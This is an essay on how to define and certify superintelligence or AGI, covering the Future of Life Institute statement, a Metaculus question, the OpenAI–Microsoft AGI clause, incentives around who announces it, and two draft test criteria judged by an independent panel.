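In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The sentence that people signed does not define superintelligence, but the introduction above it describes something that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

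That describes a machine judged alone, with a high bar for breadth and an unspecified margin. "All humans" might mean each person separately or everyone working together, which are as different as beating the best aircraft engineer and beating Boeing. The statement also doesn't specify who decides whether a machine qualifies. These gaps hardly matter in a petition, because signatories can agree that something should not be built without agreeing exactly what it is. But a court enforcing the same words would have to decide exactly what they cover.

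The forecasting site Metaculus eventually has to settle the questions it publishes. In one of them, *After a (weak) AGI is created*, casens (2021) asks how many months will pass between the first weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. To count as superintelligent, an AI must be able to do anything humans could do in 2021, at least as well as the best humans in each domain. It may design other machines to do the work, so one robot could beat professional footballers and another perform brain surgery. In late October 2025, the forecasters' estimate was 32.6 months.

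The fixed date of 2021 is a strength, as 2010 is in the DeepMind definition. But the machine has to succeed at every task, so a single sport could delay the answer long after machines had taken over science. The verdict also depends on a consensus of the media and historians. That consensus could come too early if journalists repeat a company's announcement, which is more likely now that the US government calls all AI super intelligence, or too late if historians argue for decades. The question also needs two dates, so a two-year disagreement about when weak AGI arrived would move the answer by 24 months, which is most of the estimate.

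The table applies these definitions to three imaginary machines. All of them pursue goals that people set, and none can change itself or be easily altered to do so. The *all-rounder* is as good as a typical person at nearly all mental work. The *expert* is far better than any person at every kind of mental work. The *hacker* could bring down a government by hacking its computers but is useless at anything else.

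| Definition | All-rounder | Expert | Hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No | No | No |
| Sanders and Casar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Future of Life Institute | No | Yes | No |
| casens | No | Only if it can design robot athletes | No |

The all-rounder meets the Sanders and Casar definition only if "human" means a typical person. The answers under the Hawley–Blumenthal definition all depend on the machines being unable to change themselves. If somebody found an easy way around that limit, the expert would immediately become a superintelligence in law without getting any better at its work.

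### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI tied financial terms to AGI, a lower bar than superintelligence. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by whether the machine alone outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". In December 2024 The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed to define AGI financially, as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit is easy to check, but a company could reach that figure with a popular product of modest ability, or never reach it with a highly capable one because competitors kept prices low.

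OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement in October 2025. A panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified the declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first. The public announcement named no panel members and gave no test for them to apply.

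Such a panel would have to withstand well-funded legal arguments from both sides over the meaning of "most economically valuable work". Suppose a company with revenue of $50 billion a year owes its partner a fifth of it until the experts agree that the definition has been met. Each year's delay would bring the partner $10 billion and cost the company the same.

In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, and no longer depend on its technical progress or a verdict about AGI. The companies had more to gain from a workable definition than almost anyone, but they chose a date and a cap instead. Other businesses should probably also use a date, a price or a specific ability wherever one will serve their purpose.

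### Who should announce it

A company's incentive to announce superintelligence depends on the consequences. OpenAI stood to save money by declaring AGI early under the 2025 agreement. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a company that declared superintelligence would be admitting to a crime. The same executives could therefore have good reason to exaggerate a model's abilities to a business partner and understate them to a regulator.

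Campaigners for a ban need superintelligence to be close but not yet here, because their case would be weaker if it had already arrived without doing harm. Governments have interests too. Trump prefers the new name because AI is "not artificial, it's super", and the name flatters an industry his administration promotes. A government that relied on a powerful model for defence might deny that the model was superintelligent, to avoid inspections or a treaty.

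This is a reason to give the decision to people who gain nothing from either answer, though it doesn't make any particular claim false. An independent panel can also examine unreleased models and confidential records, and can deal with cases that the rule's drafters didn't foresee.

Having several judges on a panel helps only if they judge independently. If each of seven members has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 97 per cent of the time. If all seven rely on the same company's report, they may do no better than one member alone. The members should therefore have access to the model itself, and some should come from outside AI, since a panel of only machine-learning researchers might share blind spots about medicine or law.

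A panel can't make up for a vague standard, though, because if "superintelligence" has no agreed meaning, whoever chooses the members effectively chooses the answer. To prevent this, the AI companies could appoint two members and their critics two, and those four could choose the remaining three. Nobody with shares in an AI company or money on the outcome should serve, and the panel should publish its reasons. The two draft criteria below assume such a panel, and their numbers are partly arbitrary.

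### A criterion for the machine alone

> By 31 December 2030, one AI system must beat teams of five leading experts in at least 19 of 20 families of mental work, with 100 unpublished tasks in each. The panel names 15 families in advance and the other five only after the developer has frozen the model and its software. Both sides get the same materials and budget, and up to a week per task. The experts may use any software except generative AI. On tasks with a maximum score, the system must close at least half the gap between the experts' average and that maximum. On other tasks, specialists who do not know whose work they are reading must prefer the system's work at least three times in four. Nobody may give the system hints, choose among its answers or edit them. Five of the seven panel members must confirm the result by 30 June 2031. If no developer submits a system, the question is void.

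The experts would need about 200 working years to complete all 2,000 tasks, which would cost roughly $40 million at $200,000 a year. That is too much for a forecasting site but small compared with a contract worth billions. The ban on generative AI stops the experts from handing the task to the machine they are competing against. Because hints are also banned, a result like the Riemann proof, which Alpöge steered, would not count towards a pass.

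A company's engineers might write a special program for each of the 15 published families, building in much of their own knowledge of law, medicine and other fields. With these programs, the model wins all 15, but it wins only three of the five unpublished families. Its total is 18, so it fails. This seems right, because the engineers supplied part of the machine's breadth. If the panel had published all 20 families, the company could have written five more programs and passed.

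If the test is never run, a bet can simply be cancelled and both sides get their money back. The same rule would work badly in a law, because a company could escape a duty by not submitting its best model for testing. A legislature should instead presume that any model above a set computing threshold has passed until its owner submits it for testing.

### A criterion for people and machines together

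> By 31 December 2030, an organisation of up to 50 people with AI must match the work of the best available organisation of the same size without AI in at least 18 of 20 fields. In each of those fields, it must take at most a fifth of the time and spend no more money. The panel sets three unpublished projects in each field. The organisations without AI do them in 2027, using only software that was on sale in 2021, and the panel keeps their work secret. The people in the mixed organisation may help in any way. The same AI must also attempt every project without them, and in at least ten fields the mixed organisation must finish work of equal quality at least 20 per cent faster than the AI alone. The panel runs the test every year and decides by the same vote. The first pass settles the question. If no organisation enters before the deadline, the question is void.

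Even a baseline of fifty people, a small organisation by Boeing's standards, would be expensive. If each of the 60 projects takes all fifty people three months, the work adds up to 750 person-years and would cost about $150 million at $200,000 per person per year.

The comparison with the AI alone requires people to contribute something. But this condition creates a difficulty when the AI improves quickly, as in this example.

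| Year | Mixed organisation | AI alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 4.5 times as fast as the baseline | 3 times as fast | Fail, because the organisation is too slow |
| 2029 | 10 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Fail, because the people add nothing |

In 2028 the organisation was 50% faster with its people than its AI was alone, but it fell just short of the required speed. A year later it far exceeded that speed but no longer needed the people. If the AI stays ahead, the question will resolve "no" at the end of 2030, even though the organisation has become twice as capable as the criterion requires. Testing every three months might catch a moment when the organisation is fast enough and still needs its people, but there may never be one. The panel should therefore be able to return a third verdict, that the AI reached the standard without the people, and anyone betting on the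 question should agree beforehand who gets paid in that case.
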